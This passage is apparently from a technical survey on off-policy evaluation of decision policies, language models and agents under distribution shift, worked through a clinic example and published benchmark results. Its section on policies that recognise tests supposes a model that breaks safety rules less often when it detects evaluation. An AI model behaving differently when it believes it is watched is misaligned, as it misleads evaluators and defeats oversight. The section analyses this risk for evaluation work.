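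Suppose the clinic uses a language model to write letters to patients and wants to replace it with a newer one. Each letter has 200 tokens. At every position, the old model chooses between two wordings with probability 0.5 each, while the new model chooses the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. This allows 2²⁰⁰ possible letters. Each token multiplies the letter's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 or by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A typical letter from the old model has 100 of each, so its weight is (1.2 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017, although the weights average 1.

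A typical letter from the new model has 120 of the preferred wordings, and only about 3 in 1,000 old letters have at least that many. The variance of the weights is 1.04²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 2,550. By the usual rule for effective sample size, 1,000 graded old letters count for less than one graded letter from the new model, even though the two models differ only slightly at each token and their letters might mean the same thing.

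Weighting treats two letters with the same meaning as unrelated actions if one word differs. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) reduces this problem by learning which prompt to give a fixed model and using the similarity between generated sentences. Its benchmark is a simulation, so the results don't show how well the method works with real users.

### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

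*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that standard OPE assumes nobody can run the candidate policy, whereas with a language model, generating text is cheap and human grading is expensive. The clinic can have the new model write thousands of letters that no patient sees. Another language model can judge them all, but it will make mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge with a small number of human grades. Write ĝ for the judge's grade and g for the human one. With N new responses z̃ that only the judge has graded, and n responses z that people have graded too, the estimate is

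V̂_PPI = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)].

Suppose the judge approves 80% of the new letters. The clinic also has human grades for 200 old letters, of which the judge approves 78% and people approve 70%. The correction is therefore −8 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 72% for the new model, slightly better than the old model's 70%.

PPI assumes that the old and new responses come from the same distribution. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that when they don't, PPI's bias is the difference between the average corrections the judge needs on the two sets. Suppose the judge overrates plain letters by 0.05 and confident-sounding letters by 0.20. One in five old letters sounds confident, so their average correction is 0.08, but all the new letters sound confident and need a correction of 0.20. People would then approve only 60% of the new letters, and the clinic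 would be replacing its model with a worse one.

Having people grade some of the new letters would reveal this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* sets aside human grades for each new model and uses them to test whether the judge's calibrated score is still right on average. If people and the judge disagree on 30% of the new letters, 100 human grades would estimate the judge's average error with a standard error of about 0.05, so the discrepancy of 0.12 would be more than two standard errors.

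### Matching responses by meaning

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, is for cases where people have graded only the old model's responses. It needs those graded responses, ungraded responses from the new model, a judge, and an embedding, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. It doesn't need token probabilities, which commercial models often don't reveal. The method works as follows:

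1. Have the judge grade all the responses, old and new.
2. Embed every prompt–response pair.
3. Measure the distance between each old pair and each new one.
4. Choose non-negative weights wᵢ for the old responses, summing to 1, that make the weighted old responses as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance.
5. Average the judge's grades for the new responses and add Σᵢ wᵢ [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)].

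Because step 4 leaves the weights free, its exact solution assigns each new response's 1/N share of the weight to the nearest old response. In practice the algorithm smooths the matching, which spreads each share over several neighbours. If the clinic's embedding separates confident letters from plain ones, the 40 confident old letters get all the weight. The correction then becomes −0.20 and the estimate becomes 0.60, which is correct.

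This relies on two main assumptions. The first is overlap in the embedding space, which means the old model must sometimes produce responses close to any that the new model produces. The second is that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes smoothly with it. If the embedding captured a letter's topic but not its tone, the clinic's estimate would stay near 0.72.

"Robust" in the method's name means doubly robust, not worst-case, so the estimate is also accurate if the judge is accurate everywhere, even if the weights are wrong. The method returns an estimate, not a lower bound. Xiang and colleagues assume that both models receive prompts from the same distribution.

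The case for OTROPE rests on its experiments, because its theory guarantees little precision. The error bound includes a term that shrinks like n^(-1/d₀), where n is the number of human grades and d₀ is the effective dimension of the embedded responses. For one of the paper's data sets, the estimated d₀ is about 24, so halving that term would take about 17 million times as many grades.

In a simulation, the true grade was 2 + 3x + 2s plus noise, where x stood for the prompt and s for a feature of the response. The new policy raised the average of s by τ, and the judge ignored s altogether. These are the mean absolute errors over 200 repetitions with 1,000 graded and 2,000 ungraded responses:

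| Shift τ | True value (approx.) | Importance weighting | PPI | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

OTROPE had the smallest error throughout, but at the largest shift its error was still more than half of the true value. Its correction is a weighted average of recorded errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The embedding in this test also consisted of exactly x and s, the two numbers that determined the grade, which an analyst of real texts wouldn't know. When Xiang and colleagues changed the spread of the responses instead of their average, PPI did slightly better than OTROPE.

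They then used human preferences from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. A policy's value was the share of comparisons it won against a pool of opponents. For the two GPT models the graded responses came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and for the other two policies they came from a mix of Llama and Qwen models. The judge was a majority vote of five small models. The last three columns give the mean absolute error:

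| New policy | True win rate | PPI | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.870 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.066 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, was off by 0.15 to 0.23 when used alone. This is a better test than the simulation because it compares the estimates with real human judgments that the estimator never saw. But the results depend on settings. When Xiang and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions instead of 128, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.013 to 0.106, almost the same as PPI's 0.108. An analyst with no human grades for the new model couldn't tell which setting was better.

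One check for overlap between old and new responses needs no human grades. It compares a new response's distance from the nearest old response with its distance from the nearest other new response. On Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2 the nearest old response was nearly six times as far away as the nearest other new one, a sign of poor overlap, and OTROPE's error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied between repetitions by almost as much as the average error.

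### Choosing models and evaluating agents

Choosing which of several models should answer a request involves only a few actions and no product over tokens, but using the wrong reward can still spoil the result. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) tests its selection method on a log that records both clicks and likes, treating clicks as the score and likes as the outcome that matters. Correcting perfectly for the log's bias towards some models led to a larger loss in likes than the paper's own method did. The log's bias had partly offset the bias from scoring by clicks, so removing only the log's bias left the other with nothing to offset it.

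*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes collecting cleaner data by having two models answer each prompt and showing the user one answer, picked at random, to rate. Each answer then has a known propensity of one half, like the treatments in the clinic's coin flip. The drawback is that real users see the new model's answers before anyone has approved the model.

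Agents are harder to evaluate because they act repeatedly, for example by clicking through a website, and each action changes what they see next. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared the likelihood of a recorded run under the old and new agents. In one environment the two likelihoods differed by a factor of up to e³⁵, which is more than 10¹⁵.

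Liu and colleagues' method, ADWM, avoids these ratios by learning a simulator from the log. The agent reads a simulated observation and writes an action, and the simulator then generates the next observation and predicts the reward. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs. The observations are vectors, and Liu and colleagues train their own encoder to produce them because an ordinary embedding may place texts that differ only in a negation close together, even when they lead to very different outcomes. This is also a concern for OTROPE, which relies on an ordinary embedding.

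Tests of ADWM compared its estimates with real runs in four benchmark environments, including online shopping and household tasks. Most comparisons used five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions made random, and tested whether ADWM ranked them correctly. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, compared with 0.48 for the best older method. With only five versions, the intervals were wide, and one ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Detecting that an agent gets worse as its actions become more random is also easier than ranking two competent agents. One comparison combined versions of two different trained agents, and its correlation was 0.81.

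The estimates are less suitable as values than as rankings, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only rankings. The simulator is more likely to generate observations after which the agent's likely actions resemble those in the log. In a real shop, the next page depends on what the agent has just done, not on what it will probably do later. With the full likelihood ratios, this steering term would average 1 for every page and have no effect. ADWM leaves out the old agent's probabilities because they are usually unknown, so the simulated environment partly depends on the agent being tested.

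### Staged changes for robots

A robust value covers every change in the uncertainty set, including combinations that nobody has thought of. For a robot that acts on camera images, however, it is hard to say which real changes lie within a given radius. A benchmark of staged changes instead runs the policy in each of a finite list of altered environments. The results don't depend on an estimator, but no theorem extends them to environments that aren't on the list.

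*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 42 kinds of change to simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Of these, 22 are in place before the robot starts, such as a moved object, a displaced camera or a reworded instruction. The other 20 happen while it works, such as a new obstacle, a frozen image or a failed grasp. The benchmark tested 17 policies on eight tasks. These are the success rates of four of them, in percent:

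| Policy | No change | Average, changes before the start | Average, changes during the task | Altered timing of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

Across all 17 policies, changes before the start lowered the average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes during the task lowered it by 17 to 33. These averages depend on which changes the list's designers included, and they differ from the worst case. MolmoAct2 has the highest average for changes before the start, but it never succeeded when the timing of control changed. LingBot-VA handled the timing change but succeeded in only 6.3% of runs with a displaced camera. A robust evaluation would report the lowest score on the list, which is close to zero for all four.

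Combined changes can lower a policy's success rate more than you would expect from testing each change separately. π0.5 succeeded in 77% of runs when the object's target location moved, and in 65% when the robot dropped the object along the way. If the two problems caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 50% of runs with both, but it succeeded in 23%.

The most dramatic result from combining changes is less convincing. Five policies each succeeded on at least 69% of tasks with a tighter opening and at least 86% with a recoloured object, but only 9% to 13% with both. The policies are built so differently that adding a new colour would be unlikely to make them all fail at nearly the same rate, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. The benchmark's human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks, about as many as 42 single changes to each of 40 tasks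 would produce, so they probably didn't check combinations.

The benchmark tested ten of the 861 possible pairs of the 42 changes, along with ten triples. It never varies mass, friction, stiffness or damping, so it doesn't test a heavier bowl or a slippery floor. It simulates a dropped object by placing the object somewhere within reach, not by letting it fall. Each change has a preset size for each task, so the results don't show how large a change can be before the robot becomes worse than its predecessor, such as how far a camera can move.

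Developers can also train on the listed changes. After further training on five pairs of related changes, π0.5's score rose from 48% to 70% on those changes in tasks outside that training. With obstacles in the path, it rose from 20% to 96%. The improvement is real, but a high score after such training provides less evidence about how a policy will handle changes that aren't on the list.

### When the policy can recognise a test

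With all these methods, the argument for deployment also assumes that the policy will behave in deployment as it did in the evaluated data. The clinic's rule "A for everyone" does so by definition, but a language model might not, because its responses can depend on anything in the prompt, including signs that the prompt is a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by showing models a mixture of test and real-use transcripts and asking which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, and the human baseline was 0.92. That model is now more than a year old, so current models may well do better. Recognising tests when asked doesn't show that models behave differently in them.

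A rough calculation shows how far an evaluation could understate rule-breaking if a model behaved better when it recognised a test. If the model's ratings for tests and for real prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.83 corresponds to recognising 75% of tests while mistaking 25% of real prompts for tests. Suppose the clinic's letter-writing model breaks the safety rules in 1% of letters when it classifies the prompt as a test and in 9% otherwise. It would then break them in 3% of letters during the evaluation and 7% in use.

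The policy π(a | x) in the formula for value is still a single fixed rule, but the context x now includes the clues. If every test prompt contains a clue and no real prompt does, the evaluation has no records of the contexts the model will encounter in use, just as the clinic's log had no records of children. OTROPE's embedding could hide this problem by placing a test prompt close to a real one that differs only in the clue.

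The clinic could reduce the risk by running the new model on real patients' prompts without sending the letters it writes. This is harder with an agent, because its actions have to take effect before it can take the next step. If they take effect in a simulator, the agent may be able to tell from the simulated pages that it is being tested.

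## What changes between real data sets look like

The argument for deployment requires the new environment to lie in the uncertainty set, which nobody can check in advance. But researchers have data on many pairs of populations, such as two states or the same state in two years, and comparing them shows which kinds of change happen in practice.

Most of the evidence concerns prediction models, which guess something about each case, such as whether a person has a job. A model's accuracy is the share of its guesses that are right. We can treat accuracy as the value of a policy whose action is the guess and whose reward is 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

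### Splitting a drop in performance

A model may do worse in a new place because of covariate shift, outcome shift or both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop in performance between these two causes. In their motivating example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland.

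Outcomes for the same kind of case can only be compared if both populations contain such cases. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population that gives the most weight to cases common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the frequency of each kind of case in the old population and q its frequency in the new one. They then go from the old environment to the new one in three steps:

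1. Change the mix from the old population to the shared one, keeping the old outcomes.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch from the old outcomes to the new ones.
3. Change the mix from the shared population to the new one, keeping the new outcomes.

The first and third steps measure the loss from covariate shift, and the second measures the loss from outcome shift.

Suppose the nursing home opens next to the clinic in the same year that the infection becomes partly resistant. Group 2 grows from 20% to 50% of patients, and A's success rate in group 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The value of "A for everyone" changes as follows:

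| Mix of patients | A's success rates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old (20% in group 2) | Old | 0.700 |
| Shared (32% in group 2) | Old | 0.671 |
| Shared (32% in group 2) | New | 0.568 |
| New (50% in group 2) | New | 0.550 |

The total drop is 0.15, and outcome shift accounts for 0.102 of it, or 68%.

With many covariates, there are too many kinds of case to list, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which population a case came from and use its probabilities to weight the records. Cases from either population, old or new, get more weight the more they resemble cases from the other.

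The split depends on which mix one uses to compare the outcomes. Outcome shift would account for 80% of the clinic's drop under the old mix and 50% under the new one. The definition of the shared population matters less. Cai and colleagues mention one alternative, making s proportional to the smaller of p and q, which gives 71%. All of these calculations require outcomes from the new population, so the method can explain a drop only after it has happened.

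### Census and traffic records

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this method on five sets of census and traffic records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, trains models in one place or year and tests them in another. The table shows the seven comparisons they highlight, with the drop in accuracy for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the old setting predicted its accuracy in the new one, across all the models they trained (1 would be a perfect linear fit):

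| What the model predicts | Change of setting | Drop (points) | Share due to outcome shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
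| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |

Liu and colleagues created the comparison of younger and older Californians artificially, by resampling, because covariate shift was prominent only in their comparisons over time. In the other natural comparisons shown here, outcome shift caused most of the drop, and a model's accuracy in the old setting poorly predicted its accuracy in the new one.

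Among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to outcome shift in 87.2% of cases, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%. The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. They report 169 pairs with drops above 8 points, but 169 is the total number of natural pairs in the selected settings, including the New York pair, which lost only 6.4. The percentages also exclude changes that did little damage, which may involve a different mix of shifts.

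Even so, uncertainty sets that vary only the mix of cases have a serious problem, because at any radius they leave out the main cause of most of the large drops.

Whether a change counts as outcome shift depends partly on what the records contain. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered for income in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency to the data. The drop from California to Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent outcome shift had been a difference in English proficiency that the original data didn't record. Adding it didn't noticeably help a model taken from California to South Dakota. A clinic can therefore make a covariate-only set more plausible by recording more about its patients, but only if it records the characteristics that will differ at the next site.

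### Robust training against ordinary training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training against an uncertainty set helps. They compared 22 methods, including several kinds of DRO, in more than 86,000 configurations. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven comparisons and did worse in the others. They improved notably when Liu and colleagues used data from the new setting to tune them, which a developer often can't do before deployment. The DRO methods also trained neural networks while the strongest ordinary methods used trees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust training.

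Wang, Liu and colleagues revised the study in August 2025 and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The revision covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Outcome shift was again the most common kind, and robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and the tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. This strengthens the original result, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same team.

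Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, provide a more independent check. Their 15 tasks include predicting sepsis, hospital readmission and loan repayment. Accuracy fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting income in a different region, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. None of the 19 methods consistently beat the ordinary ones. Robust methods could narrow the gap between the old and new settings, but they lost accuracy in the old one. Gardner and colleagues selected only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so their results can't show how often a change of setting reduces accuracy.

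They also found that the gap closely followed changes in the outcome's frequency. Those changes and accuracy in the old setting together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new setting. This doesn't identify the cause, because either kind of shift can change the frequency. For example, the nursing home and the resistant infection would both make recovery on A less common.

Tabular foundation models are newer but have the same weakness. They train on many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. They report that performance fell for all nine, by 0.003 to 0.060, but also mention a few slightly negative gaps, which would be improvements.

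These losses look small partly because they are measured by the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If far fewer borrowers repay their loans but the model still ranks them in the right order, this probability doesn't change, but a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cutoff would lose money. On the loan task, Gardner and colleagues found that a tree-based model lost 22.6 points of accuracy, while Loza and colleagues describe the gap in ranking as moderate.

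Another approach is to detect harmful changes once they have begun. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sets up tests of such detection on 14 data sets, one of which is split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

### A few cases from the new setting

A small amount of data from the new setting may help more than robust training. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 7,650 pairs of American states and territories in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They turned each row of a table into text, with phrases like "The [feature name] is [value]", used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for facts missing from the table.

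They counted how often this method came first among the pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point. The second column shows the results after further training on 32 labelled cases from the new state:

| Task | Embeddings alone | With 32 cases for training |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

On the insurance task, the extra training raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. Zeng and colleagues used 32 labelled cases from the new state to choose settings even in the "embeddings alone" version, so that description is not quite accurate.

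The clinic shouldn't conclude that 32 patients are enough to approve a policy. Small improvements are easy to see when averaged over thousands of pairs, but the clinic needs the value of one policy at one site. If it treated 32 new patients by coin flip, even the most precise estimator would estimate the value of "A for everyone" with a standard error of about 0.11, slightly more than A's lead over the coin-flip policy.

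### From predictions to decisions

Outcome shift can make predictions wrong without changing the best decision. Suppose a new strain lowers the recovery rate by 10 points under both treatments. A model trained on the old log would overestimate every patient's chance of recovery, and a guarantee about the candidate's absolute value would fail, but "A for everyone" would still beat the coin by 0.10.

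Conversely, suppose A's success rate falls by 10 points in both groups while B's rises by 10. The candidate loses its entire lead, but 60% of each group still recovers when a coin flip chooses the treatment, so a model that predicts recovery from a patient's group alone remains accurate.

The percentages from census data therefore don't transfer to decision policies, but the general finding is more likely to, because policies rely on the same kind of incomplete records. People with similar records can differ in ways that affect their response to treatment, and those differences can vary from place to place.

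### Estimating the hidden part of a shift

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, study the effects of actions directly. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments, testing 25 hypotheses in all. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result using only its participants' covariates and the full results from the other site.

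Prediction intervals that assumed no shift contained the second site's result less often than they should have. Adjusting for covariates such as age, education and political ideology didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

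The covariates were useful in another way, because the size of the shift in them helped to predict the size of the outcome shift. Jin and colleagues put the two on a common scale:

- To measure covariate shift, take the difference between the sites' means for each covariate, divide by its standard deviation at the first site, and take the root mean square over all covariates.
- To measure outcome shift, take the gap between the second site's average result and the average its covariates would predict. Divide this by the standard deviation of individual results around their predictions at the first site.

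On this scale the outcome shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the two roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.75. If so, the outcome shift would be smaller about 82% of the time, and it would be both harmful and more than 1.23 times the covariate shift only 5% of the time.

They explain this with a model of random change. In the model, the population consists of many small, equally likely pieces, and each piece becomes a little more or less common at the new site, independently of the others. The average of any characteristic, recorded or not, then moves by an amount proportional to that characteristic's standard deviation. The shifts in the recorded characteristics therefore indicate how far the unrecorded ones have probably moved.

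This is consistent with the finding that outcome shift does the most harm, because the two results use different units. Covariate shift can be larger in standardised units and still lower the success rate less. When the nursing home opens, the clinic's covariate shift is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.40 = 0.75, but the candidate's success rate falls by only 0.075 because A's success rates in the two groups are similar. An outcome shift of the same standardised size would lower it by 0.34, because most of the variation in recovery on A occurs within the groups.

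The rule sets δ for outcomes from data that are often available before deployment. For small shifts, a standardised outcome shift of t corresponds to a KL radius of about t²/2. Suppose a second clinic has 25% of its patients in group 2. Its covariate shift is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, so the allowance for outcomes is 1.23 × 0.125 = 0.154, which gives δ ≈ 0.012. The new patient mix alone lowers the candidate's value to 0.69, and the allowance lowers it further to about 0.62. For the nursing home next door, the same rule gives a floor of about 0.21, which is too low to support any decision.

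The resistant infection shows the rule's main weakness. The infection doesn't change the mix of patients, so the covariate shift is zero and the rule sets δ to zero. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like replication projects, where many small accidents make the sites differ. They wouldn't expect the claim to hold if one site recruited students and another recruited middle-aged people.

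Some of the agreement between the two measures may also come from noise. In their theory, both estimates contain the same sampling error term, which can be large when a site has few participants. A hospital with large samples would have less of this noise, so the ratio of 0.75 might not apply there.

### Changes that deployment causes

Replication sites differ for reasons unrelated to any policy, but a deployed policy can change its own environment. Cai and colleagues list changes in user behaviour among the causes of outcome shift, and a new policy often gives people a reason to behave differently.

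Suppose the clinic chooses the tailored policy, A for group 1 and B for group 2, and learns each patient's group from a questionnaire. When a coin flip decided treatment, the answers had no effect on it, so patients had no reason to lie. Once patients learn that their answers now matter, half of group 2 might claim to be in group 1 because they have heard that A is the better drug. The policy's value would then fall from 0.74 to 0.72. The old log contains only honest answers, so the clinic can't use it to estimate how many patients will lie.

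Heavy use can also weaken a treatment, so a fair comparison uses each policy's value in the environment it creates. The coin gives A to half of patients, and "A for everyone" would double that. If the extra use bred resistance and lowered A's success rate by 10 points in both groups, the candidate's value would be 0.60, the same as the coin's today. When resistance came from outside the clinic, the break-even drop was 20 points, because the coin's value fell too. Here it is 10 points, because A would have stayed effective under the coin.

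The actions can change as well. Between the policy's choice and the patient's treatment come staff, stock levels and safety rules, and uncertainty about what they will do is sometimes called runtime uncertainty. Write k(a′ | x, a) for the probability that a patient in context x gets treatment a′ when the policy has chosen a. The policy that patients actually experience is

π̃(a′ | x) = Σₐ π(a | x) k(a′ | x, a).

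If the clinic knows k, and k depends only on recorded facts, it can evaluate π̃ with the usual estimators. Otherwise the result can vary a lot even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the candidate chooses A for everyone and doctors give B to 20% of patients instead:

| Patients whom the doctors switch to B | Value |
|---|---|
| All of group 2 | 0.74 |
| A random 20% | 0.66 |
| Group 1 patients only | 0.64 |
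| Only patients who would recover on A and not on B | 0.50 |

Past overrides may not predict k well. Staff who overrode a coin flip because they knew it was random may defer to a learned policy, or they may distrust it even more than the coin flip.

Routine administrative decisions can have a similar effect. If the pharmacy orders 20% more A than it used last year, it will have 600 doses for the next 1,000 patients. The other 400 will get B, and the candidate's value will be 0.62 instead of 0.70.

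An uncertainty set centred on the old log can miss these changes for several reasons. The usual sets vary the patients and their responses but assume that the policy's choices take effect. The analyst may base δ on past differences between sites, but those arose without the candidate policy. Patients who adapt by misreporting their group are all trying to get the same drug, so their behaviour doesn't fit a model of many small, independent changes. Even a small live trial can miss the effects of scale, since giving A to a few more patients won't cause much resistance.

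### Does a worst case have to be realistic?

Defenders of robust evaluation can reply that a lower bound only has to be below the value the policy achieves, even if it doesn't describe the typical change. The disappointing results for DRO don't refute this, because they concern the accuracy of robustly trained models. A direct test would calculate a lower bound from the old data and count how often performance in the new setting fell below it.

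Jin and colleagues did something close to this with prediction intervals. Intervals based on a worst-case outcome shift contained the second site's result as often as they should have, once the analysts had used the data to set the size of the shift. An analyst facing a new site wouldn't have those data. These intervals were also too wide. Intervals based on the covariate-shift rule were much shorter and still had valid coverage.

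The size of the drops in the benchmarks also supports the defenders. For a model with 80% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy over a joint KL set is 10 points lower at a radius of 0.03 and 15 points lower at 0.06. Thirteen of the 15 TableShift tasks had gaps smaller than 15 points. This comparison is rough because the models started from different accuracies, but it suggests that a modest radius would often have been enough. The Michigan voting study used radii of up to 0.4.

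The floor can hold even when the real environment is outside the set, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. California and Puerto Rico differ in language, jobs and much else, so the full KL divergence between them is probably far above 0.03. A joint set with a radius of about 0.03 would still have given a low enough floor for the income model, because whether the floor holds depends only on how far accuracy falls.

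A valid floor can still be too low to help decide whether to deploy a policy. At a joint radius of 0.06, the candidate's floor is 0.535, well below the coin's current value. A covariate-only set gives a higher floor, but it leaves out the resistant infection.

The defenders' reply holds if the set includes large enough changes of the right kinds and the candidate still does better than the coin. Suppose the clinic's doctors are confident that group 2 won't exceed 40% of patients and that A's success rates won't fall by more than 5 points. The candidate's worst value is then 0.60, and the coin's value in the same environment is 0.575. But if A becomes less effective only because the clinic gives it to everyone, the coin's value would still be 0.60 and the candidate would have no advantage.

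## Offline estimates compared with live results

Running the policy is the only way to find out whether an offline estimate was right. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, because running a policy there is easy. Website operators can try a new policy on some visitors, and a few have published how the results compared with their offline estimates. Hospitals have rarely run such tests.

### Benchmarks in simulators

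Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran 33 estimators on eight simulated tasks, from small grids to Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps. They found each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. They measured each estimator's squared error from that value and counted how often it came within 10% of the best estimator.

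No estimator was the most accurate in every condition. The most reliable was MAGIC, which mixes doubly robust estimates with direct predictions. With predictions from fitted Q-evaluation, MAGIC was among the most accurate methods in 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7% for the best pure weighting method. Lengthening the task made errors about ten times as large, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated made them about 100 times as large. On Enduro, none of the regression methods was convincingly more accurate than the average return in the log.

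A company choosing among several policies needs to know their order more than their exact values. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides 10 to 96 policies for each task and uses rank correlation and regret@k as well as absolute error. Rank correlation compares the estimated order with the true one. Regret@k is the difference in true value between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates.

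The rank correlation between offline estimates and live results was 0.69 on tasks where the logs covered the possible situations well and offline algorithms had learned the policies from those same logs. It was 0.25 on tasks where the policies came from elsewhere and the logs could be as narrow as a few thousand steps of human demonstrations.

The best estimator again depended on the task. With well-matched logs, learned simulators and fitted Q-evaluation did best overall, but weighting was among the best methods on the task of making a simulated humanoid run. Voloshin and colleagues had found learned simulators among the worst of the direct methods. Both results may be right, because Fu and colleagues found that the design of the learned simulator made a large difference. Their benchmark also omits the propensities, so the weighting methods had to estimate them.

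The estimators also failed in different ways. On tasks where the learned simulator did badly, it gave all the policies similar values. Where fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it greatly overestimated the poor policies, which is worse if someone intends to deploy the policy with the highest estimate.

How well offline estimates match live results depends largely on how far a policy departs from the logged behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for algorithms that keep the new policy close to that behaviour. For an algorithm without this constraint, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks, but the policy chosen by the estimate still usually outperformed the policy with the median value.

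Later benchmarks have mostly kept this design. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds measures of risk and uses more varied candidates. The risk measures matter because regret@3 is zero whenever the best policy is among the top three, even if a live test of the other two would hurt people. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests a new estimator on ten policies per task and again reports error, rank correlation and regret. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) runs its chosen policies in a simulator that matches the offline data, and accurately describes this as a test of "best-case offline-to-online transfer".

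In all these studies, the same environment produced both the log and the true values. The studies therefore show how accurate an estimator is when the policy changes, but not whether its estimate would remain accurate if the environment changed. Voloshin and colleagues also left missing coverage and hidden confounding to future work.

### Thirty-nine live tests at Criteo

Criteo is an advertising company that chooses which products to show in online banners. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) compared offline estimates with the results of 39 of Criteo's A/B tests, which covered hundreds of billions of recommendations. For each test, they used the records of users who got the old policy to estimate how many more clicks the new policy would get, then compared that estimate with the difference found in the live test.

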